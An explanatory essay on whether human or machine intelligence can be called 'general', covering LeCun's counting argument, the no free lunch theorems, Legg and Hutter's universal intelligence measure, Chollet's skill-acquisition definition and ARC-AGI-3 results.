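The exact figures for the brain hardly matter. If the brain had a thousand times as many synapses, the fraction would still be about one in 2^(10^301,030), because the change is too small to affect the rounded exponent.

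### The same limit for every machine

Some rules have no shorter description than a complete table of their answers, with one bit for each input pattern. A memory that could hold any rule would therefore need 2^n bits for n binary inputs. LeCun's estimate of 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits for the brain is enough for 51 inputs, which need about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ bits, but not for 52. Each added input doubles the memory needed, so even a much larger memory could handle only a few more inputs.

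| Memory | Bits | Most inputs for which it could hold any rule |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain, on LeCun's figures | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 51 |
| A trillion such brains | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 91 |
| One bit for each atom in the observable universe | about 10⁸⁰ | 265 |

A black-and-white image of 17 by 17 pixels has 289 inputs. Even a computer that used every atom in the observable universe could not store an arbitrary rule for sorting such images.

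Allowing mistakes barely changes this limit. If a brain had to answer correctly for only nine patterns in ten, one brain could work for many similar rules, but there would still be too few possible brains to cover every rule that takes 53 inputs.

LeCun concluded in 2019 that people are "ridiculously specialized", but by this standard so is any superintelligence. Both cover practically none of the space of possible problems, so we can't conclude from the count that people are more specialised than a machine. If we compare the number of rules each covers instead of the share, larger systems have an enormous advantage. A machine with twice the brain's memory has the square of the brain's number of possible states.

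The count is also a poor guide to which useful tasks a system can do. In 1998 LeCun and his colleagues described LeNet-5, a neural network with about 60,000 adjustable parameters. It misclassified only about one in a hundred handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard test collection. At 32 bits each, its parameters take up about 1.9 million bits, enough to store any rule with 20 inputs. MNIST images have 784 pixels, but LeNet-5 could classify them because the rule that separates a 3 from an 8 is far from arbitrary. Small changes to an image rarely turn one digit into another, and the same strokes recur in many places.

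In 1949 Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, proved that arbitrary rules also take very large circuits to compute. He studied circuits made of switches, and later versions of his result cover the logic gates in computer chips. When n is large, almost every rule with n inputs needs a circuit of at least roughly 2^n/n parts. The proof again uses counting, since there are far more rules than small circuits. For 300 inputs, 2^n/n is about 7 × 10⁸⁷, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

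Some rules need much smaller circuits. To find out whether an odd number of a million fibres are on, an engineer needs only 999,999 gates, each of which turns on only when its two inputs differ.

Shannon's result applies even to a circuit designed for a single rule. Nobody could build such a circuit for a typical rule with 300 inputs. Most of the problem space is therefore beyond both narrow and broad systems, so its size is no reason to prefer narrow ones.

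### The no free lunch theorems

The count limits which rules a system could ever hold, while the no free lunch theorems are about learning a rule from examples. David Wolpert published the first theorem in 1996. The following year, he and William Macready published a version for search, which means looking for the best of many options by trying them one at a time. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) summarizes both as showing that all algorithms perform equally well if all problems are equally likely.

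LeCun cites these theorems against the idea of a completely general intelligence, and Goldfeder and colleagues use them to reject any definition of AGI that requires ability at every computable task. They argue that no finite system could meet such a definition, so it is useless as a goal.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the learning version with bowls of oatmeal. Someone wants to predict whether she will like a bowl from its temperature, colour and smell, each of which has two possible values. There are eight kinds of bowl, and so 256 possible rules for which kinds she will like. Suppose she has tried six kinds and disliked them all. Four of the 256 rules fit her experience, one for each combination of likes and dislikes for the remaining two kinds. One learner expects the pattern to continue and predicts that she will dislike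 both, while another expects it to reverse and predicts that she will like both.

| Truth about the two remaining kinds | Errors if the learner expects the pattern to continue | Errors if the learner expects it to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes both | 0 | 2 |
| Likes only the first | 1 | 1 |
| Likes only the second | 1 | 1 |
| Likes both | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If the four possibilities are equally likely, each learner makes one error on average, and so would any other learner.

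The same thing happens with any number of features and examples. If a rule fits the data so far, reversing its answer for one unseen case produces another rule that fits equally well. All the rules that fit the data form pairs like this, so exactly half of them give the answer yes for that case. If every rule is equally likely, the examples therefore provide no information about unseen cases.

On these terms, LeCun is right that a learner can succeed at only a small share of problems. With 1,000 unseen cases, a learner gets 600 or more right on fewer than one in a billion of the rules that fit its data, and the best possible learner does no better than one that guesses by flipping a coin.

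Three closed boxes can illustrate the search version. Each box is either empty or contains a prize, so there are eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens two boxes will find at least one prize in six of the eight, whichever boxes she opens and however she uses the first result to choose the second. Wolpert also points out that, averaged over all possible landscapes, a program that looks for the lowest point by walking downhill does no better than one that walks uphill.

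Wolpert applies the same reasoning to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. Researchers hold back part of their data, train each method on the rest, and pick the method that best predicts the held-back data. Picking the method that predicts it worst would work equally well on average over all possible problems. Wolpert regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, but says nobody has managed to write down the assumption about the world that would justify it.

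He does not conclude that scientists should stop using it. He also denies that the theorems recommend treating all problems as equally likely. They follow from a more general formula for the performance an algorithm can expect:

expected performance = Σ P(f) × (performance on problem f)

The sum runs over all problems, and P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f. An algorithm does well if it suits the problems that are likely to come up. In the oatmeal example, suppose there is a 70% chance that the taster will dislike both remaining kinds, and a 10% chance of each of the other three possibilities. The learner that expects the pattern to continue then makes 0.4 errors on average, while the other learner makes 1.6.

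### Why real problems are easier

The main objection to both of LeCun's arguments is that not all possible problems are equally likely to occur in the world. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, ask what someone should expect after seeing a blue sky for a thousand years. If all sequences of colours are equally likely, the sky is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Treating all problems as equally likely therefore assumes that nobody can ever learn from experience, so it is not a neutral starting point. Sterkenburg and Grünwald make the same criticism and see little significance in a proof that all learners are equal in a universe where learning is impossible.

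Real problems usually have some structure. One way to measure it is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string of data. A very short program can print a million ones, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses normally has to contain those results, so it must be about a million bits long.

Very few strings have much structure in this sense, because there are far more strings than short programs. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) cites a formula showing that the chance that a randomly chosen string can be produced by a program at least k bits shorter than itself is at most 2^(1−k). For k = 20, that is about one in 500,000.

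Goldblum and colleagues use this fact to prove a no free lunch theorem. Suppose a million items have random yes-or-no labels. With very high probability, no 1,000-bit program can save more than about 0.1% of the bits needed to record the labels. To predict the labels much better than chance, a program would have to be long enough to contain a large part of the answers. LeCun's count has the same explanation. Most rules are impossible to learn or to store in a small memory because they have no pattern that a shorter description could use.

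Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, both standard image collections and tables on many subjects. In most cases the compressed labels and the network needed to recover them together took up far less space than the original labels, which would almost never happen with random labels.

They also found that neural networks favour simple patterns. GPT-3, an early LLM, gave much higher probabilities to number sequences that came from short formulas, and the effect was stronger in larger versions. Untrained language models showed a similar preference. This preference is an inductive bias, an assumption that leads a learner to favour some patterns before it has enough data to decide. Because simple patterns occur in almost every field, one bias can be useful for a wide range of problems.

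Lattimore and Hutter proved that a preference for simplicity can, in theory, help a learner. They weighted problems by the programs that generate them, counting a program twice as much as one that is a single bit longer. With these weights, some learner does better than chance on average. They call this result extremely weak because it does not show how much better the learner does.

Even a learner with a good bias needs suitable examples. Lattimore and Hutter imagine a learner that always picks the simplest rule that fits its data. It has to label the 16 four-bit strings, and the correct label is always the string's first bit. If it sees only the eight strings that start with 0, it will probably decide that the label is always 0 and get the other eight wrong. With a random selection of strings, it will probably find the correct rule.

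The weighting also affects how we judge definitions of intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues dismiss Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition as unachievable because it covers every computable environment. But Legg and Hutter give simple environments much more weight than complex ones. Patternless environments count for almost nothing, so a system could score high without doing well in most environments. The definition may still be unachievable, because doing well across all the simple environments would be very hard, but the size of the problem space is not enough to establish that.

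### Wolpert's reply

Wolpert answers that Lattimore and Hutter get their result by assuming a distribution that favours simple problems. Some algorithms do better on that distribution, which is consistent with his theorems. He adds that knowing problems are unevenly distributed does not tell anyone which algorithm to use, since the distribution could favour any of them. All search algorithms perform equally well when averaged evenly over all possible distributions.

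Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this last step repeats the original mistake at a higher level, because Wolpert has given no reason to weight all the distributions equally either. They think the burden of proof is on him to justify that weighting before he asks users of an algorithm to show that the world suits it.

They defend a weaker claim that needs no weighting. For any fixed procedure that turns data into conclusions, there is some situation in which it fails and another procedure succeeds. Every such procedure therefore needs an inductive bias, and every bias is wrong in some situation. But many standard methods let the user supply a set of assumptions along with the data, and researchers can prove that such a method does well relative to those assumptions. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains that this defence is limited because nobody can show that any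 one set of assumptions works in every situation.

Wolpert is right that logic alone cannot prove that the future will resemble the past. But LeCun's forecasts assume that machines will learn from video and other data, and that they will eventually match people in every domain. This requires the world to have enough structure to learn from, so he cannot use an average over mostly structureless worlds to limit what a machine will learn in this one. The weaker statement still rules out a perfect learner for all problems, but it does not limit how many real problems one learner can master.

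According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis agreed that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problems it is learning. He still calls brains extremely general, because he thinks they could in principle learn anything computable.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) goes further and objects that the theorems would make general intelligence futile, which contradicts experience. LeCun's answer is that people experience only the problems they are able to notice, so their success may show only how well they fit the part of the world they can perceive.

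### Entropy and hidden structure

LeCun makes the same point when he compares people to someone studying a gas, who may be missing structure in what physicists call entropy. Four grams of helium at room temperature and normal pressure fill about 25 litres and have an entropy equivalent to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ bits, or 22 bits per atom. Someone who knew only the temperature and pressure would need that much more information to specify the exact state of the gas. This is about four billion times as much as LeCun's estimate for a whole brain.

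Some things that look like noise have hidden structure. A cipher can stretch a secret 128-bit key into billions of bits that look random. A short program can produce the whole sequence from the key, but someone who has only part of the sequence cannot predict the rest without breaking the cipher. In physics, Erwin Hahn showed in 1950 that atomic nuclei whose magnetic signal has faded can produce it again after a suitable radio pulse, because the nuclei only seem disordered and the pulse restores their hidden order.

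But almost all the rules LeCun counts have no description much shorter than the full table of answers, so they contain no pattern for a better mind to find. LeCun came close to this point in the 2019 interview from AI Podcast Clips, where he compared his argument to Kolmogorov complexity and said that every string is random except the ones you can write down. If so, people's failure with a typical rule is no more of a blind spot than their failure to predict a fair coin.

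We learn more about how general human intelligence is from problems that have structure. Fewer than 2^1,000 rules have a description shorter than 1,000 bits, and a brain can store any one of those descriptions. The difficulty is therefore in discovering the rule from examples or applying it fast enough.

Chess is a good example because its rules fit on a page. According to The Decoder, LeCun says people are weak at chess because they explore possible sequences of moves slowly and can keep only a few in memory. This is much better evidence than the Boolean count that people are specialised, because chess programs don't share this limitation. For the same reason, it doesn't support the claim that every system must be equally limited.

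Nobody knows what share of all structured problems people can solve. LeCun may be right that it is small. To find out, researchers would need a way to sample structured problems without favouring the kinds people notice, and neither his count nor the no free lunch theorems provide one.

### The scrambled optic nerve

LeCun's thought experiment about the shuffled optic nerve involves a problem that has structure. He predicted that even an infant would never learn to see normally after the operation, yet the shuffle destroys no information. Listing the new position of each of the million fibres takes about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 megabytes, a tiny amount compared with 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits. A brain that could learn this list and apply it would see as well as before, so LeCun's prediction depends on how the brain is wired rather than on how much it can store.

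Nobody has done this experiment, but neuroscientists have rerouted vision in animals. Starting in the 1980s, Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the part of the thalamus that normally handles sound. The thalamus is a relay station deep in the brain, and it passed the signals to the auditory cortex. Many cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, although they were arranged in a less orderly way.

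In *Visual Behaviour Mediated by Retinal Projections Directed to the Auditory Pathway* (2000), Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested what such ferrets perceived. They rewired one side of the brain and trained the animals to go to one spout after a light and another after a sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, they went to the light spout. The ferrets evidently saw with cortex that normally processes sound, though less sharply than normal ferrets do.

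The ferret results are evidence against one kind of specialisation, since they show that a piece of cortex can take on much of another piece's work if it receives different signals early in life. But they do not refute LeCun, because the surgeons redirected the fibres without shuffling them, and neighbouring points in the animals' view still activated neighbouring points in the cortex. The rewired cortex could therefore rely on the assumption that LeCun's surgeon would violate.

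The effect of scrambling a neural network's inputs depends on the network's design. LeCun is best known for developing convolutional networks, in which each unit in the early layers receives signals from a small patch of the image. This design relies on neighbouring pixels being related, so shuffling the pixels removes most of its advantage. LeCun compares the visual cortex to such a network.

In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer receives every pixel, and the connections start with random strengths. The network starts with no information about which pixels are adjacent, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way makes no difference to how well it can learn. Networks of this kind can classify about 98% of MNIST digits correctly, shuffled or not. Convolutional networks, which are built on the assumption that nearby pixels are related, classify more than 99%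 of the normal images correctly, so the assumption helps, but a network can learn the task without it.

In *An Image is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches* (2024), Duy-Kien Nguyen and colleagues showed that this also works for photographs. They gave a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, each pixel as a separate item with a learned position code. The network started with no information about which pixels were neighbours. On small images it did at least as well as a standard version that receives square patches of pixels. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, this network would only have to learn different position codes, though training methods that crop or shift images would have to account for the shuffle.

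*Learning the 2-D Topology of Images* (2007), by Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, showed that a program can recover the approximate positions of pixels after an unknown shuffle. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so the program compared how pixels varied across many images and placed those that varied in similar ways near each other. About a thousand images were enough to place about a thousand pixels.

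Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and online advertising, rearranged each row into the shape of an image, and gave the result to convolutional networks. These networks mainly assume that neighbouring pixels are related, which was false for these images. The networks still learned patterns that held for new data, and Goldblum and colleagues proved this with a mathematical bound on the networks' errors. An inductive bias can therefore help with some problems without making a system useless for others.

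LeCun is probably right about the infant. Local connections suit the brain because long ones take up space and energy. If a million neurons each received signals from all million fibres, the first step of vision alone would need 10¹² synapses, a hundredth of LeCun's total for the whole brain. A computer can handle this kind of wiring more easily, or it can use a program like Le Roux and Bengio's to put the pixels back in order first. The thought experiment therefore shows one way in which human vision is specialised and a machine can be more general than a person.

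## Generality as the ability to learn

Hassabis accepts that brains and machines have limits, but he thinks LeCun has mistaken what "general" means. In a December 2025 reply reported by The Decoder, he argued that a general system has an architecture that can, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and foundation models (large AI models, such as LLMs, trained on broad data and adapted to many uses) approximate Turing machines. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

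LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, since he objects to calling human-level intelligence "general". He granted that a trained person with unlimited pens and paper is Turing complete. But he said this person would be horribly inefficient at most computational problems, and that efficiency matters whenever time and memory are limited, as in chess.

### What Turing completeness guarantees

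A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into squares, and a finite table of rules. At each step it reads the symbol in one square, and the rules determine what it writes there, which way it moves and which rules apply next. Some of these machines, called universal, can read a description of any other Turing machine from the tape and imitate it. A system is Turing complete if it can do the same, given unlimited memory and time. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk working on squared paper, so a person with enough paper is Turing complete.

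The unlimited time matters a great deal. If a chess program performs ten billion simple operations a second, a person working by hand at one operation a second, without a break, would need about 317 years to reproduce one second of its work.

LeCun made a comparison with neural networks, his own field. A network with two layers can approximate any function, but it would need an impractical number of units for most interesting functions, so engineers build networks with many layers. Logic circuits can also need far fewer gates when they have more layers. Checking step by step whether an odd number of 30 inputs are on takes 29 gates, but a circuit with one layer of AND gates feeding a single OR gate needs 2²⁹ AND gates, or about 537 million.

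Turing completeness is also a weak requirement. A 1980s home computer with unlimited memory would meet it, yet would learn nothing until someone programmed it. Hassabis therefore needs the stronger claim that brains can learn anything computable, which is false if taken literally.

Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis in 2010, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that no program can learn to predict every computable sequence of zeros and ones, even with unlimited time, memory and data. He counted a sequence as learned if the program eventually stops making mistakes. For any predictor, someone can build a sequence by running it and always writing down the opposite of its prediction. The predictor gets every symbol wrong, although the program that generates the sequence is hardly longer than the predictor.

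For example, a predictor might guess whichever symbol has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie. It guesses 0 first, so the sequence that defeats it starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the second symbol is 0. That makes a tie, so it guesses 0 again and the third symbol is 1. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0 for ever, a pattern a child would recognise. A cleverer predictor would learn this sequence but fail on another one. If brains are approximate Turing machines, as Hassabis holds, the theorem applies to them too. A teacher could get round it by giving the learner the program that generates the sequence, but the learner would then be following instructions rather than working the sequence out from the data.

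Legg also proved that, for any limit n, some predictor can learn every sequence that a program of up to n bits can generate, and that this predictor needs to be only slightly longer than n bits. This result is more favorable to Hassabis, because it means one learner can be more general than another even though neither is universal. But Legg's method runs all the candidate programs side by side, and there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ of them for a limit of 100 bits, so LeCun's point about efficiency still applies.

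Goldfeder and colleagues answer Hassabis in a similar way. They deny confusing his two terms and say that people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if brains are roughly Turing complete, which they consider far from obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention.

LeCun and Hassabis agree that finite systems must specialise to some degree. They also hold similar views on current AI. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January that Hassabis considered existing systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and that both men doubted that LLMs would lead there. Their remaining disagreement is narrow and concerns how widely people can learn with the time and memory they have, and whether that range is wide enough to be called "general".

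### Chess, Go and what people find hard

Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2,882, while the best chess programs are rated around 3,600 on lists based on games between programs. The human and program ratings are not on exactly the same scale, so the gap is only approximate. Under the rating formula, a player who is d points behind can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) of the points. A player who is 700 points behind can therefore expect under 2% of the points, or about one draw and 28 losses in 29 games.

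People are evidently weak at chess by this standard, but losing to a machine does not make them specialised. A decathlete loses the 100 metres to a sprinter and the shot put to a shot-putter, but is still the least specialised of the three. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defined the kind of intelligence that Hassabis wanted to set aside, makes a related observation about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

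Whether people or machines play chess more efficiently depends on the resource being measured. LeCun is right that people are inefficient if that resource is time. But Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, while IBM put Kasparov's rate at about three, and Deep Blue won the match only narrowly, by 3½ to 2½. Measured by positions examined, Kasparov was tens of millions of times more efficient.

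Hassabis replied to the chess argument that it is amazing that humans invented chess at all, along with everything from science to the Boeing 747. He added that Carlsen's achievements are remarkable for a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering. These examples show a wide range of ability, but much of it is collective. Chess took its modern form over about a thousand years, and nobody could design a 747 alone. People also invented chess for themselves to play, so it had to be a game they could follow and enjoy.

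Moravec's paradox is the observation that chess is easy for computers and walking is hard. It is better evidence of specialisation because it concerns a pattern across tasks. In 1988, Hans Moravec attributed the pattern to evolution, which has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years but has had little time to refine abstract thought. As a result, people see without effort but do long division badly.

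The paradox compares people with the computers of a particular time, so the order of difficulty it describes can change. No program could reliably recognise faces in 1988, but phones now do it in a fraction of a second. The paradox also supports a weaker claim than that of Goldfeder and colleagues, who say people are "completely incapable" of tasks outside the range that mattered for their existence. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have shaped the brain for it, yet most children learn to read if someone teaches them. Human ability is uneven in a way that reflects our ancestors' lives, but people can learn to do much that their ancestors never did.

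LeCun also exaggerates how bad people are at Go. He has said that the best players thought they would need two or three handicap stones against a perfect player and turned out to need eight or nine. A handicap stone is an extra stone that the weaker player puts on the board before the game, and nine is roughly what a professional might give a decent club player. In January 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art beat Ke Jie, then widely considered the strongest human player, after giving him two stones. In December 2019 Lee Sedol, who had lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, took two stones in each of two games against the Korean program HanDol, winning one and losing the other.

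Programs have improved since then, but these results suggest a gap of about two or three stones. A perfect player might be much stronger than any program. Nobody knows, because nobody has solved Go on a full-size board.

Superhuman Go programs have their own blind spots. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a leading program without computer help during play. Using a strategy that another program had discovered, he slowly surrounded a group of his opponent's stones while drawing its replies to other parts of the board. Human players would have noticed the danger easily. This weakness resembles the one in Legg's proof, since someone who can study a predictor closely enough can find a pattern it will miss.

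### One number for every environment

Legg and Hutter started from an informal definition, in which intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything the agent can act in, such as a game, a puzzle or a job. At each step the agent receives an observation and a reward, and then chooses an action. The formula in *Universal Intelligence* combines its results in all environments into one number:

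Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, Υ(π) is its universal intelligence, and μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count most.

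Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it earns a high reward only at chess, one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A basic program that records which actions have earned rewards would score higher. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would do. They described much of the brain as "quite specialised" for handling signals from the human senses, and wondered whether some learning programs might score about as high. They anticipated LeCun's view that humans are specialised, yet still put people, chess computers and every other agent on one scale, so that view is compatible with a scalar measure.

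Its weakness is the way it weights environments. Suppose there are only two environments, whose shortest programs are three and five bits long. Their weights are then 2⁻³ = 1/8 and 2⁻⁵ = 1/32.

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Total, weights 1/8 and 1/32 | Total, weights 1/32 and 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1156 | 0.0406 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0750 | 0.1125 |

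A leads B with the original weights but trails if the weights are swapped. A leads whenever the first environment has more than 1.4 times the weight of the second. Each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight, so A leads if the first environment's program is at least one bit shorter than the second's, and B leads if the two programs are equally long.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Adding a translator lets a program run in another language, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of a translator. A difference of 100 bits usually matters little, for example when a file takes a billion bits to describe. But the formula uses the length as an exponent, so the same difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

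Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much the choice of language can change an agent's score. AIXI is a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score when it and the measure use the same language. Leike and Hutter constructed an environment in which an agent that takes the same first action as AIXI never receives any reward again, while an agent that takes any other first action receives the maximum reward forever. A suitably designed language can give this environment 99% of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. Descriptions of other environments become only about seven bits longer, because seven bits are enough to reduce a weight by a factor of 100.

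Leike and Hutter also proved the reverse, that for any agent a computer can run, some language brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes, even if the agent does nothing. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that changing the language can alter the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if people kept to simple languages. That may be true, but nobody has found a principled way to decide which languages are simple enough. One proposal is to accept only languages that need a short translator from some standard language. According to Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), this doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard language.

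The measure also has a practical drawback, since it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate in general. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Joel Veness acknowledge that the definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. They instead tested simple learning programs on a random sample of environments written in one small programming language. This gives usable scores and makes the choice of language explicit.

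Dominance needs no weights, but it cannot rank agents across so many environments. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other if every computable environment counts. Wherever two agents first act differently, some computable environment rewards one agent's choice forever and never rewards the other's. This is the best mathematical support for LeCun's remark that one cannot compare two minds. But the proof depends on environments that punish an arbitrary action forever, and few real situations do that. People can rank agents once they decide which environments matter, as they always do in practice.

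### Efficiency in acquiring skills

François Chollet made that decision part of his definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a chosen range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it needed and how far it had to generalise. He claimed only that this definition would be useful for research, not that it was the one true definition.

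For each task, the score is

ω × θ × GD / (P + E)

averaged over the ways training might go, and then over all the tasks in the range. The value someone places on the task is ω, and θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it. The other three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. P, for priors, is the part of the solution built into the system from the start. E, for experience, is the relevant new information it received in training. GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the part of the solution that neither the initial system nor the simplest response to the training examples supplies.

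Suppose two systems learn the same task, with ω × θ = 1, a generalisation difficulty of 0.6 and priors of 0.1. If the first needs experience of 0.2, it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. If the second needs 0.5, it scores 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1, so it is half as intelligent on this task. A chess program with all its skill written in by hand has nothing left to generalise, so its generalisation difficulty and its score are both close to zero, however well it plays. By this measure, a child who learns chess in a few weeks is more intelligent than Deep Blue.

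*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people intuitively mean by the word. Legg and Hutter raised a similar difficulty in 2007 when they asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster, but the adult can solve far more problems.

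Chollet's measure gives a single number once someone has chosen the tasks and their values, and he calls those values subjective. He proposed choosing tasks that matter to humans because he wanted to measure human-like intelligence. A different choice could reverse the order of two systems, as in the toy case above.

### Whether learning speed is one number

Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition of superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) is closest to Chollet's. SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and also to useful tasks outside the human range. They object to Chollet's word "general" and to his view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence.

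The definition doesn't need a single score. A system meets its first half only if it can learn to beat people at every task people can do. This is a form of dominance, so nobody has to weigh one task against another. The difficulty arises when someone uses the proposed metric, learning speed, to judge which of two systems is closer to the goal. Because "utility" is undefined, the tasks have no weights. Even equal weights would not be enough to settle the comparison, as an example with two systems that each learn two tasks can show.

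| System | Time to learn task 1 | Time to learn task 2 | Average time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 100 hours | 50.5 hours | 0.505 tasks an hour |
| B | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours | 0.05 tasks an hour |

B is the faster learner by average time, but A is ten times faster by average speed. Goldfeder and colleagues could avoid choosing between these averages by reporting a separate speed for every task. But they also say that treating intelligence as a checklist of fixed skills misses the point, and reporting separate speeds would still describe intelligence with a list.

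Learning speed also depends on whether one counts hours or games. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and overtook a leading chess program after about four hours of practice. It played 44 million games against itself during its full nine-hour training run. Someone who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. AlphaZero learned in far fewer hours than any person, but it needed far more games.

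Unlike Chollet's formula, the SAI metric does not account for prior knowledge. The teenager in LeCun's driving example needs only about 20 hours of practice, but has already spent 17 years learning how objects move. An LLM can pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, but only after training on trillions of words. Counting only the time spent on the new task makes LLMs extremely fast learners of many tasks, which is awkward for a critic of LLMs. Both the teenager and the LLM look much slower if earlier learning is included.

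Chollet's organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, made all these choices explicitly when it built its test, *ARC-AGI-3*. The test consists of 135 small puzzle games on a coloured grid, with no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, rules and goal. The accompanying paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists several kinds of efficiency, including time, computation and risk, and describes combining them into "a single scalar" as an opinionated decision. The scalar is based on the number of actions a player needs.

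The designers had ten members of the public try each game and used their results to set a human baseline. An AI's score for a level is (h/a)², where h is the baseline number of actions needed to complete the level and a is the number the AI needs, with little extra credit for beating the baseline. An AI that takes 100 actions where people take 10 therefore scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all the games.

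Squaring penalises trial and error, but it can also change the ranking. Suppose people need 12 actions for every level of two games. One AI needs 20, so its efficiency is 60% in both games. Another matches people in the first game but cannot complete any level of the second, so it averages 50%. Squaring lowers the first AI's score to 36% and leaves the second's at 50%, which puts the second AI ahead.

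When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a top score of 0.37%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It also describes an experiment that shows why priors matter, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game when it had software people had designed for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

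Six months later, on 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% on a set of games the public cannot see. If GPT-6 Astra was equally efficient on every level, this score means it took about 26% more actions than the human baseline. The later test used software that let the model carry its own notes forward. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar help tripled GPT-5.6's score by letting it retain its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. But a tripling is much smaller than the rise from under 1% to 62.7%.

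This result counts against LeCun's May 2026 statement that current LLMs cannot solve new problems without prior training, at least for small puzzle games. People are still far more efficient in terms of cost. The run cost $26,000 for 55 games, or about $470 a game, and the designers chose games that people can finish in about 20 minutes. The score doesn't reflect this cost because it counts only actions that affect the game, not the computation between them.

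### The criticism of AGI definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a useful definition of AGI must describe something achievable, be consistent and let people measure progress. They conclude that all the leading definitions fail. They are right that the term has too many meanings. Some researchers say AGI has already arrived and others say it is far away, partly because they use the term differently. But several of the paper's individual criticisms are weak.

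Goldfeder and colleagues most often object that a definition is inconsistent because it calls something "general" that covers only human tasks, or only some of them. This objection is about the name, and a misleading name doesn't make a definition inconsistent. Biologists can define "jellyfish" consistently even though jellyfish are not fish. Similarly, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues' definition uses a well-educated adult as its standard, and researchers can test a system against that standard whether or not adults are general. Goldfeder and colleagues reject Chollet's definition on the same ground, although their own closely resembles it.

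Goldfeder and colleagues also go too far when they argue that no system with finite resources could meet one definition of AGI. Researchers at Google DeepMind defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of tasks at or above human level. The argument would be good against a definition that required ability at every possible task, but "a wide range" is much less than that.

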